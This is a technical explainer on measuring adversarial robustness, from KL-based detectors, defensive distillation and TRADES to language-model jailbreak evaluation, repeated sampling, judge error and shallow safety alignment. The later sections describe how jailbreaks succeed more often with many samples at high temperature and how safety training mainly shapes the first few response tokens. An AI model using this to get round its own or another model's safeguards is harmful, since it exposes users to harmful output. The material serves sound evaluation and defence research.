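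When the system raises an alarm, it uses the classifier's prediction for the rebuilt image. On MNIST, an FGSM attack with ε = 0.3 reduced accuracy from 99.28% to 17.11%, and the defence restored it to 98.19%. An autoencoder trained to copy pixels, used instead, restored it to 96.10%. These attackers knew the classifier but not the defence. Vacanti and Van Looveren also propose using the KL score to detect ordinary image corruption that harms the classifier's performance.

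Checking whether the predicted label changed may serve the same purpose as KL divergence. On CIFAR-10, *Nowhere to Hide* (2022) uses the KL divergence between the predictions for an image and its reconstruction. On a task with very many classes, where KL did not separate the predictions clearly, it records only whether the label changed. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) compares a KL threshold with label disagreement for detecting attacks on text. It chooses the threshold on a set with equal numbers of correctly and wrongly classified texts, which is unlike most real traffic. If only one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs, fewer than 2% of the inputs it flags are attacks.

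*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) uses KL divergence to detect attacks. Its detector compares an image's internal features, scaled to sum to one, with the average features for each class. It finds the closest class under KL and again under a version of L0 that counts unusually large differences. If the two classes differ, it reports an attack. The idea is that KL responds to small changes spread over many features and L0 to large changes in a few, so an attacker who can change the image only by a limited amount can't easily make both measures pick the same wrong class.

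On CIFAR-10, with PGD at an L∞ budget of 2/255, this detector caught 81% of attacks, and 94% of its alarms were correct. Replacing L0 with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two lists, reduced the share caught to 62%. A version with extra features that separate the classes caught 97%, and 96% of its alarms were correct. Li and Shoukry prove that detection is guaranteed if the classes are far enough apart in feature space and other conditions hold. In their test with CLIP on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, only 510 of 5,000 images met the requirement at this budget.

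A high detection rate can also come from a fragile classifier. With CLIP, a detector that combined KL, L0 and cosine similarity caught 94% of attacks. Li and Shoukry found that the attack had damaged the features so badly that the three measures gave essentially random predictions, which seldom agreed.

All such figures depend on whether the attacker knows about the detector. Ledda and colleagues (2023) describe a detector that used the variation between repeated predictions and caught 96% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 with 1% false alarms. An attack that also reduced this variation evaded it 98% of the time, though with much larger perturbations. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* therefore calls for testing every detector with an attack designed against it.

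The share of attacks caught and the false-alarm rate show how well a KL-based detector works. Comparing the labels predicted for the two versions of the input is enough if the attacks that matter nearly always make those labels differ. If an attack like ACE left the labels the same, this comparison would miss it, but KL might still detect it. If the detector reports a probability of attack, that probability needs to be calibrated so that an operator can weigh the harm of a false alarm against that of a missed attack.

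## When does a KL-based robustness score mislead?

Ranking models by KL divergence can mislead because the score depends partly on how confident each model is, and confidence can change while robustness stays the same. The measure still has advantages, since a developer can compute it without labels and it detects changes that accuracy misses. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2019) proposed a KL-based score, and its experiments show both the advantages and the weakness.

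### One over the largest divergence

For an image x, the score is

$$\psi(x) = \frac{1}{\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(P(x)\,\|\,P(x+\delta)\big)}$$

The score is the inverse of the largest KL divergence the tester finds by gradient ascent, so a higher score means a more stable prediction. A largest KL of 0.01 nats gives a score of 100, and a KL of 1 nat gives a score of 1.

Yu and colleagues wanted a measure that depends on the model and not on the tester's choice of attack. Accuracy under PGD can look high when a model masks its gradients, and one of their main examples was defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot and colleagues published in 2016. It relies on a temperature T in the softmax:

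$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a temperature near zero puts almost all the probability on the top class. The developer trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records its probabilities for the training images. The developer then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when the second network is put into use.

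In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the distilled network compensates for the high temperature by learning much larger logits. On MNIST, the absolute values of an ordinary network's logits added up to 5.8 on average, compared with 482 for a network distilled at T = 100. At T = 1, such large logits make almost every prediction nearly certain, and the gradient of the cross-entropy vanishes.

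Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of one few-pixel attack to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the distillation temperature T, made two smaller changes to the attack, and succeeded on 96.4% of images by changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and needed to change 45 pixels, so distillation had added no real protection.

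Yu and colleagues compared their score with accuracy under two 30-step attacks, one on cross-entropy and one on margin loss. These are the MNIST results at an L∞ budget of 0.3. (Gradient inhibition is another defence that makes gradients vanish.)

| Training | Accuracy under PGD on cross-entropy | Accuracy under the margin-loss attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5% | 0.5% | 89.8 |
| Defensive distillation | 97.1% | 0.0% | 70.5 |
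| Gradient inhibition | 97.8% | 0.0% | 87.0 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 92.3% | 90.3% | 958.4 |

The distilled model's score is close to the undefended model's, which agrees with the margin-loss attack, although PGD alone makes the distilled model look more robust than the adversarially trained one. The CIFAR-10 scores follow the same pattern, at 58.3 for ordinary training, 60.5 for distillation and 182.6 for adversarial training.

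### Multiplying the logits by a constant

Yu and colleagues computed these scores from normalised outputs instead of the model's softmax probabilities. To show why, they multiplied or divided the weights and biases of each network's final layer by 100. This rescales all the logits by the same factor, so the predicted label stays the same for every image, attacked or not. The table gives the scores computed from softmax probabilities.

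| Network | Training | Original | Logits × 100 | Logits ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.012 | 1,677.8 |
| ConvNet | Adversarial | 39.6 | 5.33 | 377,443 |
| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 0.963 | 0.0097 | 3,178.8 |
| ResNet18 | Adversarial | 17.11 | 0.158 | 128,089 |

Dividing an undefended ConvNet's logits by 100 raises its KL-based robustness score to 42 times that of the adversarially trained ConvNet with unscaled logits. Rescaling can also make a robust model score worse than an undefended one: the robust ResNet18 falls to 0.158 when its logits are multiplied by 100.

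Multiplying the logits by 100 is equivalent to using a softmax temperature of 1/100. The effect of this scaling on KL depends on whether the attack changes the label, as the two cat photographs from earlier show. The attack on the first photograph moved the logits from 4, 2 and 0 to 2.5, 3 and 0.5, which changed the label. The attack on the second moved them from 4, 1 and 0 to 2, 1.5 and 0, which left the label the same.

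| Logits multiplied by | KL in nats, label changes | KL in nats, label stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.338 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 50 | practically 0 |

With large logits, the model assigns almost all probability to one class both before and after the attack. If the attack changes the predicted class, KL is roughly the new class's attacked logit minus the old class's, which grows in proportion to the logit scale. If the predicted class stays the same, KL approaches zero.

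With small logits, all the probabilities are nearly equal, and KL depends only on how much the logits moved relative to one another. The two attacks moved the logits by the same amounts, apart from a constant added to every logit, so the KL is the same even though only one attack changed the label. *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for networks that learn from another network's probabilities. At high temperatures, minimising KL mainly matches the two networks' logits, and as the temperature approaches zero, it mainly matches their labels.

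The measured scores fit this account. Inverting them shows that multiplying the undefended ConvNet's logits by 100 raised its largest KL from about 1.04 nats to 83 nats, a factor of 80. Dividing the adversarially trained ConvNet's logits by 100 reduced its largest KL by a factor of about 9,500, close to the factor of 10,000 that the quadratic approximation predicts for small changes.

### What the normalisation measures

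To remove the effect of scale, Yu and colleagues replaced softmax with another way of turning logits into numbers that sum to one:

$$\tilde z_i = \frac{z_i}{\max_j |z_j|} + 1, \qquad P_i = \frac{\tilde z_i}{\sum_j \tilde z_j}$$

Dividing the logits by the largest absolute logit cancels any constant factor. After this division, the undefended ConvNet scored 58.3 with its original logits, 59.5 with them multiplied by 100 and 57.9 with them divided by 100.

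But P no longer consists of the model's own probabilities. For the second cat photograph, softmax gives 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, while the normalised values are 0.471, 0.294 and 0.235. If a digit classifier has a logit of 20 for "3" and 0 for the other nine digits, softmax gives "3" a probability of almost 1, while the normalisation gives it 2/11, or 18%. A doctor or lender who acts on the softmax probabilities can't use a score based on the normalised values to judge how far an attack might move those probabilities.

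The normalisation also makes the score sensitive to adding a constant to all the logits, which does not change the softmax output. In the second cat example, the attack produces a normalised KL of 0.0123 nats, whose inverse is about 82. Adding 10 to every logit, before and after the attack, lowers the normalised KL to 0.0008 nats and raises its inverse to about 1,270. A developer could make this change by adding 10 to each bias in the final layer. Yu and colleagues tested only multiplication and division.

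Scores from datasets with different numbers of classes are not comparable. The undefended ImageNet model scored about 170,000, although it had only 4.6% accuracy under the margin-loss attack. With 1,000 classes, even a complete switch from one class to another hardly changes the normalised values. If one logit is 20 and the rest are 0, moving the 20 to a different class gives a KL of 0.0007 nats, compared with 0.063 nats for ten classes. This explains a factor of about 90 between the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 scores, which actually differ by a factor of about 2,900. By default, PyTorch averages the KL terms over the classes instead of summing them, which would contribute another factor of 100.

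### Was a new metric needed?

The margin-loss attack reduced the distilled model's accuracy to zero in 30 steps, the same number PGD used. Yu and colleagues used this result to show that their score was right. Their comparison therefore supports replacing a weak attack with a better one at least as strongly as it supports replacing accuracy with KL.

The normalisation probably contributes more to the result than KL does. If a distilled model is almost certain of the same class for the clean and attacked images, the gradient of the KL, q − p (attacked minus clean probabilities), is practically zero. When the top logit exceeds every other by 110, the gradient rounds to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. A search on the softmax probabilities could then stall, miss the perturbation that flips the label, and report a tiny KL and therefore a very high robustness score. Carlini and Wagner had removed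 the same obstacle by dividing the logits by T.

The score also agrees less closely with accuracy across different types of network. Among the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, ConvNet and DenseNet had almost the same accuracy under the margin-loss attack (38.7% and 38.8%), but ConvNet's score was 28% higher. ResNet18 had the best accuracy, at 43.1%, but a lower score than ConvNet. Some disagreement is expected because KL and accuracy measure different things, but it means a tester can't use the score in place of robust accuracy when comparing different designs.

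Yu and colleagues describe the score as identifying an upper bound on how far a model's predictions can diverge. The maximum divergence would be such a bound, but gradient ascent may find a smaller value. The score is then too high, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

The paper's scores also vary in ways that neither scale nor sampling explains well. The undefended ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 has a normalised score of 67.9 in one comparison and 110.9 in another. Yu and colleagues report that 1,000 images are enough to bring the deviation between batches below 5% on CIFAR-10, so the two comparisons may have used separately trained copies of the network. The 43-point difference is more than four times the difference between 67.9 and the 77.8 scored by a ResNet18 trained with a moderately effective defence.

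A KL-based score can also mislead when the tester averages it across images. Suppose the largest KL is 0.01 nats on one image and 1 nat on another, so their scores are 100 and 1. The average score is 50.5, but one over the average KL is 1.98. Averaging the scores gives most of the weight to images whose predictions hardly moved, and can hide severe failures on the rest.

### Models that train on the same quantity

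A KL-based score favours models whose training penalises KL. The best-known method of this kind is TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues derived by splitting the robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of images that the model labels correctly but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. Neither this error nor the error on clean images changes smoothly with the weights, so TRADES minimises a smooth substitute for each. It replaces the clean error with the cross-entropy on clean images, and the boundary error with β times the largest KL divergence from the model's clean prediction to its prediction under any attack within ε.

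The original paper also allows other losses in place of KL and uses cross-entropy when describing its experiments. The choice affects training because minimising the cross-entropy between the two predictions, unlike minimising KL, also rewards confidence on clean images.

Zhang and colleagues found that raising β from 0.1 to 5 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 increased accuracy under PGD from 26.53% to 50.64% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. A larger network with β = 6 had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.43% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD. Croce and Hein later measured 53.08% for the larger network with AutoAttack. This 3.35-point drop is close to the 3.00-point drop for the PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues, so the published TRADES model's robustness was largely real.

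The KL term in TRADES training resembles the denominator of the score from Yu and colleagues, apart from their normalisation. A good score for a TRADES model therefore shows partly that the training worked as intended. It does not show whether the model also makes fewer errors under attack.

Training can lower KL by making the attacked prediction more like the clean one, or the reverse. The slopes of KL with respect to the clean and attacked logits are

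$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_i^{\text{clean}}} = p_i\Big(\log\frac{p_i}{q_i} - \mathrm{KL}\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_i^{\text{attacked}}} = q_i - p_i$$

For the second cat photograph, the slope of KL with respect to the "cat" logit is 0.141 on the clean side and −0.362 on the attacked side. A training step that reduces KL therefore raises the attacked cat logit and lowers the clean one. Lowering the clean logit makes the model less confident on unperturbed images. The cross-entropy term counteracts this, and the balance between the two terms depends on β.

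Low confidence alone can give a fragile model the better score. Suppose that, under the worst perturbation, one two-class model's confidence in the correct label falls from 0.95 to 0.75, while another's falls from 0.55 to 0.45, so it now predicts the wrong label. The KL is 0.144 nats for the first model and 0.020 for the second, which gives scores of 7 and 50. A model that assigns equal probabilities to all classes on every image has a KL of zero and an infinite score.

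### When TRADES overstates its own robustness

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that some training runs produce models with masked gradients. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds. One run had 24.41% accuracy under 10-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack, a normal difference. Another had 28.72% under PGD but only 10.42% under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced the second model's accuracy to 12.15% by itself.

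A run counted as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. The table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten on CIFAR-100 at a learning rate of 0.1.

| β | Batches of 128 images | 256 images | 512 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Instability was less common with fewer classes. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 256, only one of 18 runs was unstable. The β of 6 that researchers commonly use on CIFAR-10 was the safest value in these tests, so the finding doesn't cast doubt on every published TRADES result. It matters most for users who lower β to gain clean accuracy on a problem with many classes. Reducing the learning rate during training did not help at β = 1. All three of those runs were unstable, and their average accuracy was 28.80% under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack.

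Li and colleagues trace the problem to the KL term. In the run they examined most closely, the KL term's gradient jumped in several batches as the instability began, while the cross-entropy term's gradient stayed fairly steady. In some epochs, the model labelled attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. They suggest that the model had overfitted to the perturbations from the KL search and that gradient-based attacks could no longer easily change its predictions. *LTD* (2021) describes the same danger for adversarial training generally, since masked gradients can keep the training attack from finding strong examples.

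The same 10-step KL search would probably find a small KL for such a model, and so give it a high score, because the search would use the same gradients that kept PGD from finding errors. Li and colleagues did not compute KL scores.

To detect the problem during training, they used a measure of how far an attack is from finishing. For an L∞ budget, it is

$$\mathrm{FOSC} = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla L(x')\|_1 - (x'-x)\cdot\nabla L(x')$$

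where x′ is the attacked image and L is the loss that the attack maximises. FOSC is zero if every pixel value has already moved as far as it can in the direction that raises the loss. A large value means that the attack could still make progress. When FOSC exceeded a threshold, they added random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. This reduced the average gap between PGD and AutoAttack from 14.71 to 4.51 points, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.92% to 19.99%.

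A tester could use FOSC to check a KL search too, by setting L to the KL divergence. This check would not detect every failure, because FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero.

### Newer KL losses

*Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Tian and colleagues, 2024) proves that training on KL is equivalent to training on the sum of a weighted squared error and a cross-entropy with soft labels, which are full sets of probabilities instead of a single correct class. Of the two slopes above, the one on the attacked side gives the cross-entropy part, with the clean prediction as its label. The one on the clean side gives the squared error part, because it depends on weighted differences between the two sets of logits.

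If the first prediction comes from a fixed model, as when one network learns from another, the clean side has no effect on training. Cui and colleagues changed the loss so that the squared error always contributes. *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach. On their code page for the decoupled loss, the developers claim the best AutoAttack results as of May 2023. They judged the loss by robust accuracy, so the claim doesn't depend on the quantity they trained on.

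*D2R* (2025) trains a model to follow another model's predictions on clean images, and combines KL with mean squared error. It keeps KL because KL is very sensitive to subtle changes in probability, though this is true mainly for classes with low probability. A rise from 0.001 to 0.011 adds far more to KL than a rise from 0.400 to 0.410, while the squared error is the same for both.

*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) adds KL to the attack instead of the training penalty. The attack maximises the cross-entropy with the correct label plus the KL from the clean prediction. According to the paper, the KL term is meant to disrupt the whole output and prevent attacks that leave the order of the classes unchanged.

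The slopes cast some doubt on this explanation. Writing t for the one-hot label, the slope of the combined loss with respect to the attacked logits is

$$(q - t) + (q - p) = 2\Big(q - \frac{t+p}{2}\Big)$$

which is the slope of twice the cross-entropy with a label halfway between t and p. For a confident, correct prediction, p is almost equal to t, so the KL term adds hardly any new direction. For an uncertain prediction the two directions differ more, but even a very large KL doesn't guarantee a new order.

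### KL, cross-entropy and margin loss as attack objectives

The same slopes show when each loss gives an attacker a useful direction.

| Loss | Slope with respect to the attacked logits | Needs the correct label? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | q − t | Yes | Nearly zero when the model is certain and correct |
| KL from the clean prediction | q − p | No | Zero at the original image, and nearly zero while the model stays certain of the same class |
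| Margin loss | +1 for the strongest wrong class, −1 for the correct class | Yes | Considers only two classes at a time |

If the clean prediction is wrong, maximising KL pushes the model away from it and may correct it, which is a further drawback for an attacker who wants errors. Maximising cross-entropy or margin loss avoids this because it always works against the correct label.

The slope of the margin loss doesn't shrink as the model becomes more certain, which is why this loss revealed that defensive distillation wasn't robust. The margin still changes with the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein warn that extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Their DLR loss stays the same when the logits are shifted by a constant or scaled by a constant factor, so it avoids the weakness in Yu and colleagues' normalisation.

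In a comparison of 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, Auto-PGD left an average accuracy of 49.46% with margin loss, about one point more than with DLR and 4.5 points less than with cross-entropy. On individual models, margin loss was up to 21 points weaker than DLR and never more than 5 points stronger. Cross-entropy can fail by much more. On one CIFAR-10 defence, Auto-PGD left 89.48% accuracy with cross-entropy and 0.00% with the targeted version of DLR. For models trained under L2, the choice of loss made little difference.

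Croce and Hein did not include KL in this comparison. Its gradient is close to that of cross-entropy whenever the clean prediction is confident and correct, so it should fail in many of the same ways. Margin loss or DLR is better for finding images that the model misclassifies. A tester who wants the largest KL should still maximise KL, but also compute the KL of the images that other attacks find and keep the largest value for each clean image. This works because any allowed image gives a lower bound on the largest KL, whichever loss produced it.

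### When two models' KL values are comparable

To compare two models' KL scores, the tester has to use the same test images, classes, norm, budget, order of predictions in the KL divergence, logarithm base and averaging method for both. Even with these settings matched, the comparison depends on the models' confidence and clean accuracy, and on the strength of the search for adversarial examples.

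If people will act on the models' probabilities, the tester should compare those probabilities as they are, because differences in confidence will affect users. If the aim is to compare the networks themselves, the tester should first choose a temperature T for each one. One way is to choose the T with the lowest negative log-likelihood on a separate set of clean, labelled images, and keep it fixed during the attack. Multiplying a model's logits by 100 then multiplies its fitted T by 100, so the probabilities stay the same. Adding the same constant to every logit has no effect either, because the tester still uses softmax.

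A fitted temperature does not help if the models differ much in clean accuracy. A classifier that ignores the image and always outputs the class frequencies can have accurate probabilities on average, and its KL is zero under every attack. KL should therefore be reported with clean and robust accuracy, and a lower KL counts in a model's favour only if the models being compared have similar clean accuracy.

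The search has to be equally thorough for both models, with several losses, random starts and at least one attack that uses no gradients. Even then, finding 0.2 nats for one model and 0.3 for another does not prove that the first is more stable, since a better search might find 0.5 nats for it. Proving that requires an upper limit for the first model that is below a value found for the second. Randomised smoothing can provide such a limit for vote shares, as in the earlier example with σ = 0.5, where the limit was 0.5 nats for an L2 perturbation of size 0.5. If a perturbation of that size moves another smoothed classifier's vote shares by 0.7 nats, that classifier is less stable in the worst case.

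## How do these metrics carry over to language models?

Lp distance does not transfer directly to language models, because their input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can brighten a pixel by 3%, but can't change the token "cat" by 3%. Each token has an identification number, but these numbers are arbitrary, so the difference between two of them doesn't measure how similar the tokens are.

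An attacker may also write an entirely new prompt. In an image test, the picture must still show a cat, so it makes sense to measure how far the altered picture is from the original. Researchers testing language models often look instead for a jailbreak, which is any prompt that makes the model give a harmful answer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a harmful answer is a failure whatever the prompt was, so there is no original to stay close to. Researchers therefore almost always put no limit on the attacker's input.

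A distance is still useful when the original text determines the right output. For example, if a model labels a film review as positive, a typo should not change the label.

### Measuring a change to text

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The distance depends on whether a tester counts characters, words or tokens. Turning "The drug is safe" into "The drug is unsafe" takes two character insertions or one word substitution, and reverses the meaning. Turning it into "The medicine poses no danger" takes four word edits but keeps the meaning.

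Another budget limits how many tokens the attacker may add to a fixed prompt. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a fixed number of tokens that the attacker fully controls. Like an L0 budget, it limits how many entries change but not what they become. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 20 added tokens allow about $10^{90}$ combinations.

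Fluency depends on the attacked text alone, not on its distance from an original. The usual measure is perplexity, which a language model computes from the probability it gave each of the n tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text before token t. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05 have a perplexity of 6.3, so on average they were about as hard to predict as a choice among six equally likely tokens. A limit on perplexity excludes strings of random characters but not a well-written new prompt.

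Testers can also limit the attacker's effort. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that many attacks can succeed more often if they use more computation, make more queries or allow higher perplexity. They recommend comparing attacks at the same budget or at the same success rate.

### An L2 ball around each token

Inside the model, each token becomes an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Lp distances do apply to embeddings. In continuous adversarial training, the developer perturbs the embeddings instead of the text. Xhonneux and colleagues give each token $v_i$ its own perturbation:

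$$E(v_i) + \delta_i \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i$$

where E is the function that turns a token into its embedding. They set ε between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average size of the model's token embeddings. Because the limit applies to each token separately, the L2 distance for a whole prompt of n tokens can reach $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, or ten times ε for 100 tokens.

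Such a ball may contain no other real text. If two embeddings of average length are at right angles, the distance between them is 1.41 times that length, or 14 to 28 times the budget. A perturbed embedding usually matches no token, so an attacker who can only type text usually can't send one. Resistance to perturbations inside the ball therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to even a one-word substitution.

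In practice, some resistance carries over. Xhonneux and colleagues found that models trained this way withstood several kinds of text attack much better than before, and the training took 299 times less computation than an earlier method that trained on text attacks. In the best cases no attack succeeded, but with only 40 requests tested, the true success rate could still be as high as 7% at 95% confidence.

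*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. For simplified, linear models, it proves an error bound that falls as the radius of the embedding ball used in training grows. *MixAT* (2025) defines a set of rephrasings of the prompt alongside the embedding ball, and trains on both text and continuous attacks.

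### Attack success rate and repeated sampling

Accuracy still works when a question has one right answer, as in a multiple-choice test. A jailbreak test has no answer key, so the tester sends the model harmful requests and a judge, usually another language model, decides whether each response is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of requests, not of attempts, on which the attack succeeds.

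Language models usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Many testers draw K responses to each request and count a success if the judge flags any of them:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{k \le K} J(r_{n,k})$$

where $J(r_{n,k})$ is 1 if the judge calls the kth response to request n harmful, and 0 otherwise. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful and the samples are independent, the chance of at least one harmful response in 100 is

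$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} = 0.63$$

This calculation needs the chance for each request, not the average over all requests. The three invented models below all average 1% per sample.

| Chance of a harmful response | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 392 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every request | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% |
| 2% on half the requests, never on the rest | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
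| Always on 1% of requests, never on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Success rates for different numbers of samples are therefore not comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues found this problem in a published study (*Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026). In that study, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They drew 392 responses per request for their own method and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, but drew only one response per request for the rival.

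Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of repeating requests without a jailbreak. They sent a smaller Llama 2 model 160 unaltered requests 50 times each, at a softmax temperature of 2, which makes the output very varied. The judge flagged at least one response for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had earlier found a success rate of 31% for unaltered requests on this model with one try, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage may have come from repetition.

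In another test, with 100 requests, the success rate for one sample stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for 49 samples rose with temperature. The more varied output at higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many requests but gave a small chance to others that had practically none. The rate for 49 samples rose because repeated sampling turned those small chances into successes.

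### How the judge changes the result

A judge makes two kinds of error, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how they affect the measured rate. If α is the true success rate with one sample, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \mathrm{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags.

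In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second. A tester who knows both error rates can recover the true rate by subtracting the FPR from the measured rate and dividing by TPR − FPR. For the first model, that is (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60, or 50%.

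Repeated sampling also multiplies the judge's errors. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses as harmful. If these errors are independent, the measured success rate over 100 samples is again 63%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges' ratings with those of people. Human raters labelled 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they found only 1,437 (22%) harmful, although its text gives the harmful share as 78%. Four other judges then rated a sample of these responses, half of them harmful, and were right only slightly more than half the time. Judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously, so a vote among several does not solve the problem.

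These accuracies probably understate how well judges do on all responses, because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals. But the flagged responses determine the success rate. The paper corrects published rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured rate had the lowest rate after correction. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back harmful answers that the judge missed. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, it would give 38% and 45%, both below the true 50%.

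### The choice of requests and settings

Success rates also depend on whether the requests are really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that Chu and colleagues had used to test a ban on political activities. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A model that answered the two allowed requests would look unsafe even though it had followed the policy.

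The request sets are also small. According to Beyer and colleagues, common sets have 100 to 500 requests, and some studies use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so a difference of several percentage points between two models may be due to chance.

Technical settings can matter as much. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on the same Llama 3.1 model with small changes, such as a different conversation format or lower numerical precision. The attack succeeded 71% to 85% of the time in reasonable configurations with a system message (standing instructions that precede the conversation), and 47% of the time without one. They also compared two judges on more than five million responses and found differences of up to 25% for particular attacks.

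Even a reliable attack success rate should be reported alongside a counterpart to clean accuracy. A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, like the classifier that labels every image "cat". Beyer and colleagues therefore want every safety test to also report how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon.

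Rando and colleagues conclude that the move to language models has made robustness harder to define, achieve and evaluate. Misclassified images are easy to count, but harmful outputs are not, because "harmful" has no formal definition and people without expert knowledge may not be able to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers can't always repeat a test. In their view, the field has moved to these harder problems before solving robustness to small Lp perturbations, which is much easier to measure.

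Beyer and colleagues list some reasons for less pessimism. A small set of requests is enough to show a large effect, judges are improving, and image generators advanced quickly even though the standard measures of their quality were flawed. These points support using success rates to find serious weaknesses more than they support ranking models that differ by a few points.

### KL between next-token distributions

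At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The softmax is the same as in a classifier, with tens of thousands of classes, so a tester can compute KL divergence at each step and add up the results. For a model π with an original prompt x and an attacked prompt x′, the divergence between the two distributions of whole responses is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x')\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)} \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x', y_{<t})\big)$$

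To estimate the KL divergence, the tester samples a response to the original prompt, compares the model's predictions for each next token under the original and altered prompts, given the same response so far, and sums the results. The average of these sums over many responses is the estimate. The sum grows with response length (300 tokens at 0.01 nats each add up to 3 nats), so testers have to state whether they are reporting a total or an average per token.

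Researchers have mostly used this measure to compare two models on the same text, not two prompts. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compares safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models. For 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer written by another model, it computes the KL from the safety-trained model to the base model at every token of the answer. The KL was much higher at the first few tokens than later. These per-token values show where in the answer the two models' predictions differ, but their sum is not the divergence between the models' own responses, because neither model wrote the answers.

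Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had mainly changed how a response begins. In a second test that supports this, they found that the base Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only to between 2.1% and 16.4% when they made its response start with one of five refusal phrases. A difference in only a few tokens can therefore determine the rest of the response.

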